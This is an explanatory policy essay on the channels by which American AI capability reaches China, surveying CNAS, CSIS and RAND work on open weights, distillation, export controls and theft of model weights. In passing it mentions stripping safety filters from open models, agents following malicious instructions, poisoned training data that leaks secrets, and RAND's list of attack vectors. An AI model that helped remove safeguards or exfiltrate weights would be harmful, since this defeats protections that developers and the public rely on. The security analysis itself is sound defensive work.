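# CNAS, CSIS and RAND on how American AI capability reaches China

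## The three institutions and what can leak

Chinese developers of artificial intelligence (AI) read the papers American researchers publish and download the models American companies give away. They buy American-designed chips, some of them from smugglers. Some train their own models on the answers American models produce. Hackers and insiders can also steal what the companies keep secret. People in Washington disagree about how much each of these matters, and researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and RAND have done much to shape the debate.

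The argument bears on whether the United States should restrict the open publication of AI research to keep China from benefiting. AI scientists routinely post their methods online, which speeds up American laboratories as well as Chinese ones, so a restriction would also hurt American research. Whether it would be worth that harm depends on how much of China's benefit comes through publication and how much through other *channels*, the routes by which AI capability developed in the United States reaches Chinese developers. If most of it comes through theft, the remedy is better security inside the companies, and a rule against publishing would slow American science without stopping the theft. If chips matter most, the job falls to the officials who enforce export controls. A developer who loses one channel may also rely more on the others.

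### Weights, methods, chips and answers

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called *weights*, the values that the model learns in training and that encode what it can do. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues explain why anyone would want to steal them. Training a *frontier model*, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models at the time of its development, takes huge amounts of data and computing power. Nevo and colleagues cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the finished weights can skip the training and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure of the computation into which the weights fit, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves.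 The report puts the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, though serving millions of users still takes a great many chips.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads them gets, lawfully and for free, what a thief would get by stealing them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Chinese companies now also publish the weights of many of their own strongest models.

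Methods are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term *algorithmic insights* for techniques or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Some apply before or during training, such as the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Others apply afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Other techniques make a finished model cheaper to run, such as storing its weights at lower numerical precision. A recipient still needs chips, data and capable engineers to use an insight.

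The definition excludes weights, raw data, and general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. An insight can become public, as the transformer did when Google researchers published it in 2017. The same idea is equally useful to a Chinese laboratory whether it arrives in a conference paper or on a stolen laptop, but the route affects who else gets it and when.

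Chips are the only item here that is not information. Unlike a file, which can be copied while the original stays in place, a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. Anyone who obtains enough chips can train and run models at scale, provided they also have the methods, data and engineers. The United States limits the flow of chips with *export controls*, rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives, Gregory Allen describes how the October 2022 controls restricted chip sales to China using two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which chips exchange data. Chinese buyers could still legally obtain chips that the rules did not cover.

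Many frontier companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets customers send prompts to a model and receive answers. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, which gives it part of the stronger model's skill. *Adversarial distillation* is distillation without the provider's permission and against its terms of use. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a CNAS report on the risks of Chinese AI, describes it as a way to replicate the capabilities of superior American models at a fraction of the cost. The recipient needs its own model to train, the chips to train it on, and access to a large number of answers.

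So weights and methods can each travel by publication or by theft, chips by sale or by smuggling, and outputs through the API.

### Running a stolen model and building the next one

Stolen model weights and stolen training methods benefit a thief in different ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe stolen weights as a capability that the thief can deploy at once and adapt with a little further training, without doing any research. But the weights lose value as newer models appear. A stolen method does not provide a model immediately, but it gives what they call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to successive generations of models and fit it to their own equipment. For this reason they judge some insights to be, in certain respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

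They use RLHF as an example. An adversary that had obtained the core techniques before researchers published them could have made any language model it was able to train far more usable, though the techniques alone would have given it nothing to deploy. The benefit would have compounded with each new model.

Much of the argument depends on the words "it could train". A stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief without the computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, though the thief might sell it to somebody better equipped or use it to close one particular gap. The damage therefore depends heavily on who ends up with the recipe.

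In China's case, the recipients are highly capable. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, and notes that GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, scored just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding benchmarks. Engineers who can build a model like that can surely use stolen methods. The United States tries to deny them computing power, which should make methods that need less of it especially attractive.

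How much can a method economise? For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, the computing power required for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Over a year that is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, which they round to three. Researchers often combine the two inputs into one quantity:

effective compute = physical computing power × algorithmic efficiency

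On these figures, a developer whose methods lag by a year would gain about as much from obtaining the newer methods as from tripling its number of chips. The threefold figure is an average over all kinds of progress and does not separate the methods companies published from those they kept secret, so it can't be used to estimate how much theft would add to what China can already read.

Chips and methods multiply each other's value, which also makes it hard to say which channel is the largest. When a Chinese model needed both, there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

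A secret can also lose its value without being stolen, if someone else has the same idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company should consider how likely independent discovery is before it decides what to protect. Allen gives a possible example: American firms already had a good understanding of some of the efficiency improvements introduced by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but had never disclosed them. He traces DeepSeek's approach partly to its parent company, a trading firm with long experience of making its own data centres run faster. That background makes independent discovery plausible, though it does not rule out a leak.

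### The authors and what they leave open

CNAS and CSIS are policy research institutes in Washington. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation headquartered in Santa Monica, California, and its work ranges from health care to nuclear weapons.

The main figures at CNAS are Paul Scharre and Daniel Remler. Scharre is the centre's executive vice president and wrote *Four Battlegrounds*, a book on AI and national power. According to his CNAS staff profile, he earlier led the Defense Department group that drafted its policy on autonomy in weapons. Remler is a senior fellow in the centre's technology and national security programme. He worked as a journalist at *The Economist* and later led AI policy in the State Department office for critical and emerging technology.

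Allen did his best-known work on the subject at CSIS but no longer works there. He was the first director of its Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies (CSIS 2023) and still held the post when he testified to the House about DeepSeek. By December 2025, when he testified to the Senate (CSIS, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*), he was a senior adviser. He now runs Decision Tree Research. His speaker biography for a 2026 industry event, SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, describes it as an independent research firm on the geopolitics of strategic technologies. The Wadhwani Center's director is now Aalok Mehta, who previously worked on AI policy at Google and OpenAI.

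Nevo is the founding director of RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, according to RAND's *Staff* page. He and Henry Alexander Bradley co-wrote both security reports. Lahav, the second author of the 2024 report, came from an outside company, Pattern Labs.

None of this work gives an institution's position on publication. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, and its publications reflect only their authors' views. CSIS has the same rule, and Allen opened his testimony by saying that he spoke for himself. Remler makes six recommendations in *Red Lines*, mostly for testing Chinese models and publishing the results, and none would restrict what Americans publish.

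Both RAND reports deliberately leave open what companies should publish. In the 2024 report, Nevo and colleagues exclude published models because guarding one copy of a public file protects nothing. They write that the decision to release a future model should depend on whether its risks justify controlling access, and they leave that judgement to others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take "no normative stance" on which insights companies should share and which they should secure. They describe what protection would require once someone has decided to protect something. Anyone who cites either report as a case for restricting publication is therefore adding a claim that the report does not make.

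### Shared reviewers and funders

People at the three institutions do not work entirely apart, so agreement among the institutions counts for less than it would if they did. Josh Wallin of CNAS was one of the two peer reviewers of the 2024 RAND report; the other, Michael Vermeer, worked at RAND and also reviewed the 2026 report. Allen was an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS before he went to the Pentagon and then to CSIS. CNAS announced his move to the Defense Department in *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* (2019) and praised his contribution to its research on AI and national security. Frontier AI companies also had input, since 14 of the 32 experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed were senior staff at such companies.

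Some of the money also comes from the same place. Remler's report discloses support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The RAND reports are less specific. The 2024 report acknowledges "gifts from RAND supporters", and the 2026 report lists income from operations and philanthropic gifts and grants. But RAND's *How We're Funded* lists an unrestricted gift made on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records an earlier grant of $6 million, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. He put it into a centre that RAND counts as a forerunner of the one Nevo directs.

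Federal agencies supplied about 71 percent of RAND's $469.7 million in revenue for the 2025 fiscal year, much of it for defence and homeland security. The security reports were not ordinary contract research for an agency. RAND's own centre initiated the 2026 study, which states that donors and clients have no influence over findings. CNAS claims sole editorial control over its publications. There is no sign that a funder changed a conclusion. Funding more likely affects which researchers get support. Open Philanthropy made its $6 million grant under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and a funder with that interest will tend to support researchers who already take such risks seriously.

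Allen's funding and sources differ from those of CNAS and RAND, which makes his evidence a useful check on their work. His centre at CSIS began with $5 million from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee. His testimony draws on press investigations and his own conversations with industry and government sources, but many of those sources are anonymous, so outside readers cannot consult them.

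## Leakage through research papers and open-weight models

Paul Scharre of CNAS, who has written about both published research and open-weight models, starts from the view that ideas are hard to contain.

### Ideas, hardware and people

Scharre (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds*, names four elements that decide the contest over AI: data, computing power, talent and institutions. He leaves out algorithms, the ideas that fill research papers. He explained why in a podcast interview about the book, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*. Machine learning needs data, hardware and algorithms, he said, but algorithms are "really difficult to control", so a country has to find its technical advantage in the other two. He also said AI technology spread so fast that China was often only a few months behind the newest breakthroughs, and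 gave ChatGPT as an example.

Scharre was saying fairly clearly that ideas spread too easily to contain and that hardware is the better point of control. He emphasized chipmaking equipment most. American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers control 90 percent of the world market for it, and he thought the 2022 restrictions on it were almost more important than the limits on chips, about which he had "some concerns". He took the spread of research as a given and never compared it with the theft of model weights or methods, so the interview doesn't show which helps China more.

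He also didn't think that being first with an idea counts for much on its own. He pointed out that Americans invented the aeroplane, but this gave the United States no meaningful advantage by the Second World War. Every great power had aircraft by then, and any advantage came from how well a country's armed forces used them.

Researchers carry ideas across borders too. According to Scharre, more than half of China's top computer science undergraduates go to the United States for graduate study, and 90 percent of those who take a doctorate there stay. China runs over 200 programmes to recruit scientists from its diaspora and bring their knowledge home. Scharre wanted better screening and more investigation of academic espionage, but thought cutting off the flow of talent would be one of the biggest mistakes the United States could make. A rule against publishing might do some of the same harm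 by giving scientists who want to publish a reason to work elsewhere.

### The value of widely available methods

A year later, Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, estimated how quickly AI capabilities spread. On the trends of the time, the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability fell about a thousandfold in five years. The computing power that a dollar buys was doubling every 2.1 years. Algorithmic efficiency was doubling every eight to nine months. With the faster of those two figures, five years give

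2^(5/2.1) × 2^(60/8) ≈ 5.2 × 181 ≈ 940

Better methods therefore account for far more of the fall than better chips do.

Scharre projected that by 2027, developers limited to the older chips that the export rules allowed would face training costs roughly ten times those of developers using newer chips, provided the controls kept the same threshold and worked as well as possible. Improving methods would gradually offset that penalty. A tenfold gain in efficiency is about 3.3 doublings, which would take 27 to 30 months at eight to nine months each. That fits his conclusion that restricted developers could match once-frontier models with a delay of only two to three years.

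The conclusion assumes that algorithmic improvements "continue to be widely available". Scharre noted that some leading laboratories had begun to withhold information about their best models. If methods became less available, he wrote, capabilities could spread more slowly, and progress at the frontier could also slow. This is the closest he comes to putting a value on open publication, and that value is large because the tenfold penalty would remain without new methods. But methods can also become available through hiring, leaks and independent discovery, and his model does not separate these from papers.

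Scharre's projection is now mainly of historical interest. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Leading Chinese AI founders put China roughly two years behind because it lacks computing power, according to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. The British estimate is based on finished models and one kind of task, while the founders' figure is the judgement of people who run short of chips every day. If the British estimate is a fair guide, China has done better than Scharre's projection implied. That doesn't show that research papers made the difference, because his tenfold penalty assumed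 that nobody got around the controls, and Chinese developers have also had smuggled chips and distillation.

### The case for restricting open weights

In 2024 Scharre wrote that Chinese laboratories could download the best open models and no longer needed to train large models of their own, "negating the effectiveness of chip export controls". Safeguards offered little protection once the weights were public. Researchers quickly disabled the content filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and it took 19 hours of training to make an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, a language model from Facebook's owner, Meta. Scharre suggested backing up the controls on computing power with export controls on certain trained models.

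"Negating" is too strong a word, because a laboratory that downloads a model still needs chips to serve customers and to train a successor, and it gets the model only when the developer chooses to release it. Scharre put the shortest lag between a breakthrough and an open version at about seven months. But a download may be enough for an army or a police force that wants one good model for its own use.

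Reuters reported one such case in November 2024. Six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces, had published a paper on a system called ChatBIT. They had taken a version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions for intelligence work and operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use and the company called this use unauthorised, but it had no way to take the weights back.

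The episode proves that American AI capability can reach China through open-weight models and that a licence does not prevent it. It is much weaker evidence of a military gain. The model was small and already dated, the extra training data was tiny by the standards of the field, and the researchers did not say that anyone had put ChatBIT into service. They could probably have built something similar on a Chinese model. A June 2024 CNAS commentary in Just Security observed that Chinese startups had already begun to "win the open source AI race".

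Masao Dahlgren set out the wider dispute in CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, also from 2024. Supporters of limits feared that malicious users would adapt open models to find security holes in software or explain how to make biological and chemical weapons, and that adversaries would use the weights to advance their own AI. They proposed export controls, licences and legal liability. Their opponents replied that openness speeds up research, as it had with the transformer and PyTorch, a software toolkit for building models. They also argued that outsiders who can inspect a model's weights find and repair its flaws sooner.

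Dahlgren also argued that the Pentagon can run an open model on its own computers, have it retrained on classified data, and let several companies compete to maintain it. With a closed model, he said, it depends on the company that holds the weights. He compared this to the Army's purchase of a new assault aircraft. The Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's, partly to secure the technical data that other firms would need to maintain the aircraft. He called his evidence preliminary and wanted the Pentagon to measure the savings from open models.

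Some of the brief's evidence on risk is out of date. It cites exercises in which teams planning a biological attack did about as well without a language model as with one, but those exercises used far weaker models than today's. The brief also asks whether Chinese open models would replace American ones if American companies left the market, and that question has turned out to matter more.

Nevo and colleagues at RAND say the decision to release a model should depend on its risks. By that test, a model of ChatBIT's class gave China little it did not already have. A company would give away much more if it published the weights of a model well ahead of every other open model.

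### What export law covers

The US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, generally do not apply to published technology or software. A scientist who posts a paper publicly does not ordinarily need an export licence, even though Chinese laboratories will read it.

The Biden administration kept that exemption when it wrote the first American export control on model weights. BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, days before the administration left office in January. Besides setting new limits on chips, the rule controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. It did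 not control models whose weights were freely available to the public, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains.

The BIS (2025) rule also covered closed weights produced abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips, including later fine-tuned versions. BIS warned cloud companies that train such models for certain foreign customers to ask whether those customers planned to export the weights.

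Companies also had to compare a closed model with published open-weight models to see whether the control applied, which the National Law Review suggested might be very difficult. The comparison makes sense because the government gains little by restricting a model when an equally good one is free to download. A strong open-weight release from any country could therefore leave fewer American models worth controlling.

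The control on weights never took practical effect. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the whole rule. It told enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said that a formal repeal and a replacement would follow. It objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier.

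Since then the government has shown that it can restrict a closed model by writing to its developer. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026 that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The directive treated access to a model on Anthropic's servers as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

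Published weights present a different problem because the developer can't cut off access to them. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. It is less clear whether the department could use a letter like the one to Anthropic to stop a company from publishing weights. The exemption covers what is already public, so it doesn't cover a model that is about to be released.

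### Strong open models from China

The arguments of 2024 were based on the assumption that the best open models were American. Hedlin lists four of the most capable open models in September 2026, all Chinese: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16. Within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a popular ranking for coding the visible parts of websites, replacing Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), which CNAS also carries.

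Ideas now flow towards the United States as well. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The paper also credits Chinese laboratories with advances in architecture and training that have become industry standards. American engineers can read about those advances because they were published, just as Chinese engineers could read about the transformer.

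Remler's main worry about open weights is the effect of Chinese models spreading abroad. He argues that foreign companies that build on them come to depend on China and take in Communist Party ideology and security flaws. He cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. When he wrote, it had published only three assessments, all late.

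Remler comes close to ranking the channels in one sentence of his report's introduction. Apart from China's own innovation, he writes, the party seeks advantage in software through adversarial distillation, in hardware through banned chips, and in integration through partnerships between Chinese firms. He does not list American papers, open models or stolen weights. The sentence includes no estimate of how much each route contributes, but it suggests where he thinks the present problem lies.

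Other writers now ask what the United States loses without openness, rather than what American openness gives China. In a CSIS article, *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In a RAND paper, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) recommend supporting American open models more strongly, creating incentives for permissive licences and recalibrating export controls. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, accepts targeted controls on frontier capability but argues that broad ones push developers around the world towards Chinese models and hardware.

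Companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter in August supporting American open weights, and cloud companies such as Microsoft earn money when customers run open models on their servers. Anthropic sells access to closed models. *Our position on open-weights models*, by its chief executive, Amodei (2026), responded to reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open models. He called such bans unhelpful because his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's, which would be just as dangerous if the models were closed.

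The case for restricting American releases to slow China down is therefore much weaker than when Scharre made it. If an American company publishes a model no better than the latest Qwen or Kimi, Chinese laboratories gain little from it. The argument still holds for a model well ahead of anything public, such as those that leading American companies now keep closed. Fear of misuse is another reason for restrictions, but it applies equally to Chinese open models, and American law can't stop their publication.

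Leakage through research papers is harder to judge than leakage through open-weight models. Chinese laboratories can still use a new training method from a paper even when they have no use for an older American model. The success of Chinese open-weight models is therefore weak evidence of how much Chinese developers still learn from American research.

### Beijing's own limits

China may not keep publishing its best models. In a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the speech did not settle the question, because the government habitually insists on both development and security and has yet to decide how to balance them here. The Wire China recounts that nine days before the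 speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their most advanced models, up to a ban on public release.

Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to settle on a tiered system in which developers would release basic capabilities freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China. On October 16 the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of core technologies from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve national defence, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

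Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, sees the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The details are milder than that suggests. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that, according to the ministry, most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, much as it is under American law. But a Chinese company might still need permission before it publishes a new model that contains restricted technology. Public consultation on the draft closed on November 15.

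Such limits would restrict foreign users. Chinese laboratories would still have the models, so an American open release of similar quality would help them no more than it does today. Developers elsewhere would lose access to strong Chinese models, and an American company that kept publishing its models could win over many of those developers.

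## Theft of model weights and unpublished methods

American companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, along with many of the methods used to build them. Chinese developers can't get these from publications, but they could get them through theft. RAND's two security reports are the most detailed public account of how such a theft might happen and what it would take to prevent it. The reports mainly describe vulnerabilities, and listing ways to break in doesn't show that anyone has used them against an AI company.

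### The choice of weights

In their 2024 RAND report, Nevo and colleagues focused on weights partly because a thief who has them can skip the cost of training. Weights are also easier to guard than other likely targets. They fill terabytes, so a company is more likely to notice someone taking a copy. Few employees need access to the whole file, since most can use the model through software without copying it. A model's architecture is harder to guard because an engineer can memorize it and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial brokers, so a company may not control it.

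The authors interviewed 32 experts. Besides the 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, there were six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published cases the authors compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

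- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation, which requires no break-in
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

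Most of the vectors have worked against real targets. The authors cite past breaches at Google, Microsoft, several American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL), the protection a company would need to stop attackers in that class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes in the 2026 report on methods.

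| Class | People and time | Budget | Who this includes | What the matching level adds for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: standard commercial security products |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many professional hackers | SL2: industry best practice throughout, with weights only on servers |
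| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: tighter access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state agencies | SL4: hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
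| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations a leading state most wants to succeed | SL5: weights on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. An American laboratory's exposure to China therefore depends on how much Beijing wants what it has. Nevo and colleagues cite a 2023 statement by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

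The experts also helped to score each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score roughly represents the chance that one operation could carry out that step against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. The chance would be lower against a company with better defences, and stealing the weights would usually take several steps. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company could defend itself well against criminals and its own staff and still be open to a state in these eight ways.

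The experts agreed far more about amateurs and criminals than about states, the attackers that matter most here. They disagreed especially about side channels (signals that equipment gives off, such as radio emissions) and about whether attackers have large stocks of undiscovered software flaws. The authors suspect that their scores are, if anything, too low. Many of the national security experts told them that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

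SL5 was "currently not possible" in 2024, according to the report. A company would have to protect weights to the standard for the government's most secret intelligence and keep them on a network isolated from the outside world except when the model is serving customers. That exception is the hard part, because a company that sells access to a model needs it online. The report called for new hardware to solve this and predicted that companies would need help from the national security community. Even reaching SL5 would mean only that a company could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations. Some of the experts thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no defence would ever seriously hinder an OC5 attacker.

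### A large file and a short idea

The size of a model gives its owner some protection. Suppose an American company has a secret model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and stores each parameter in one byte. The file is 2.8 terabytes:

2.8 × 10^12 bytes × 8 = 2.24 × 10^13 bits

At one gigabit per second, a thief could send out 2.8 terabytes of model weights in about six hours. At one megabit per second, the transfer would take about 259 days. A hardware limit on outgoing data, which RAND's framework introduces at SL4, could therefore slow a theft from hours to months and give defenders many more chances to catch the thief.

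The experts argued heatedly about such bandwidth limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to that work. A rough calculation helps explain the dispute. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries some 30,000 tokens of plain text per second, which is ample for a research team but far too little for a service with millions of users. The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights, and it does not prevent someone from physically stealing the disks.

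Methods have no such protection. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit in a sentence. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2026 study said that even an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The potential loss is large. The computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months, so a year's lead in methods has about the same effect as having 2.8 times as many chips. A developer with 100,000 chips who caught up by a year would get the results of about 283,000. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a 2.8-fold increase takes nearly eight months.

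That figure is for a whole year of progress, though, and a thief who overhears one technique gets only a small part of it. The same progress also makes slowly stolen weights less valuable, because by the end of a 259-day transfer, a developer with up-to-date methods could train an equally good model with half the computing power.

### What worries the experts about methods

For the report on methods, published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, half of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Thirty-eight come from the earlier report. The six new ones are:

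- former employees
- elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation towards secrets
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a company's own model leak information later

Five of the six involve what people know, say or leave in view. Participants worried most about human intelligence. They also judged several vectors feasible even for an OC1 amateur, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

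Three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, which may have influenced what the group worried about. Participants answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the authors converted the totals into scores from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack possible. The scores don't measure how often such attacks happen or how much they yield.

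Still, the concern about people makes sense, because a firewall can't stop employees from remembering what they learned, and some who leave may not realise that what they know is a secret. As the main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At level 2 of their scale for methods, managers informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. Level 3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised staff, and level 4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys. At level 5, nobody who works in one of the most sensitive compartments has access to another.

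### When a talk becomes a leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count conference presentations and casual conversations among the ways employees accidentally give away secrets. Theft and publication overlap in these settings. Suppose a researcher presents a paper that their company has approved, and someone in the audience asks why the team didn't try a more obvious approach. If the researcher explains that they tried it and it failed, they have leaked a result that wasn't in the paper. If the questioner works for a Chinese laboratory, that result might save the laboratory months of experiments. If the questioner planned the conversation to draw out the result, the leak is also espionage.

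A disclosure is therefore a leak only if the company did not permit it, but a Chinese laboratory can use the information either way. Openness also makes elicitation easier, since researchers who are used to discussing their work may not notice when a question goes too far.

The framework includes reviews of papers, blog posts and social media profiles only at level 4, which is meant to protect against standard operations by leading state agencies. Lower levels include confidentiality agreements, security training and, from level 3, formal labels for sensitive documents. To meet the benchmark, a company would have to check its papers if it was worried about Chinese intelligence, but not if it was worried only about criminals and disloyal staff. The company does the reviews itself, and only for work that might touch on sensitive methods. This is much narrower than a government restriction on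 publishing AI research, which would in any case do little to stop methods leaking through dinner conversations or employees who change jobs.

Outsiders can learn some unpublished methods without theft, by working out parts of a design from how a product behaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of a concept that competitors could easily notice and reverse-engineer. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

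### Known leaks and thefts

The public record of actual losses is much shorter than RAND's list of possible attacks. Nevo and colleagues know of one leading model that leaked irreversibly, and perhaps a second. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which had leaked onto the internet by March 2023. Anyone could then obtain it, including Chinese developers, so the effect was closer to an unplanned open release than to espionage. The possible second came from Mistral, which is a French company, not an American one. Its chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

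The best-documented theft of AI secrets for a Chinese company is the case of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment alleged more than 1,000. The files described Google's custom AI chips and networking cards, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Prosecutors said its documents showed plans to copy Google's computing platform and improve it for China's needs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left Google.

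In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On August 20 the trial judge threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

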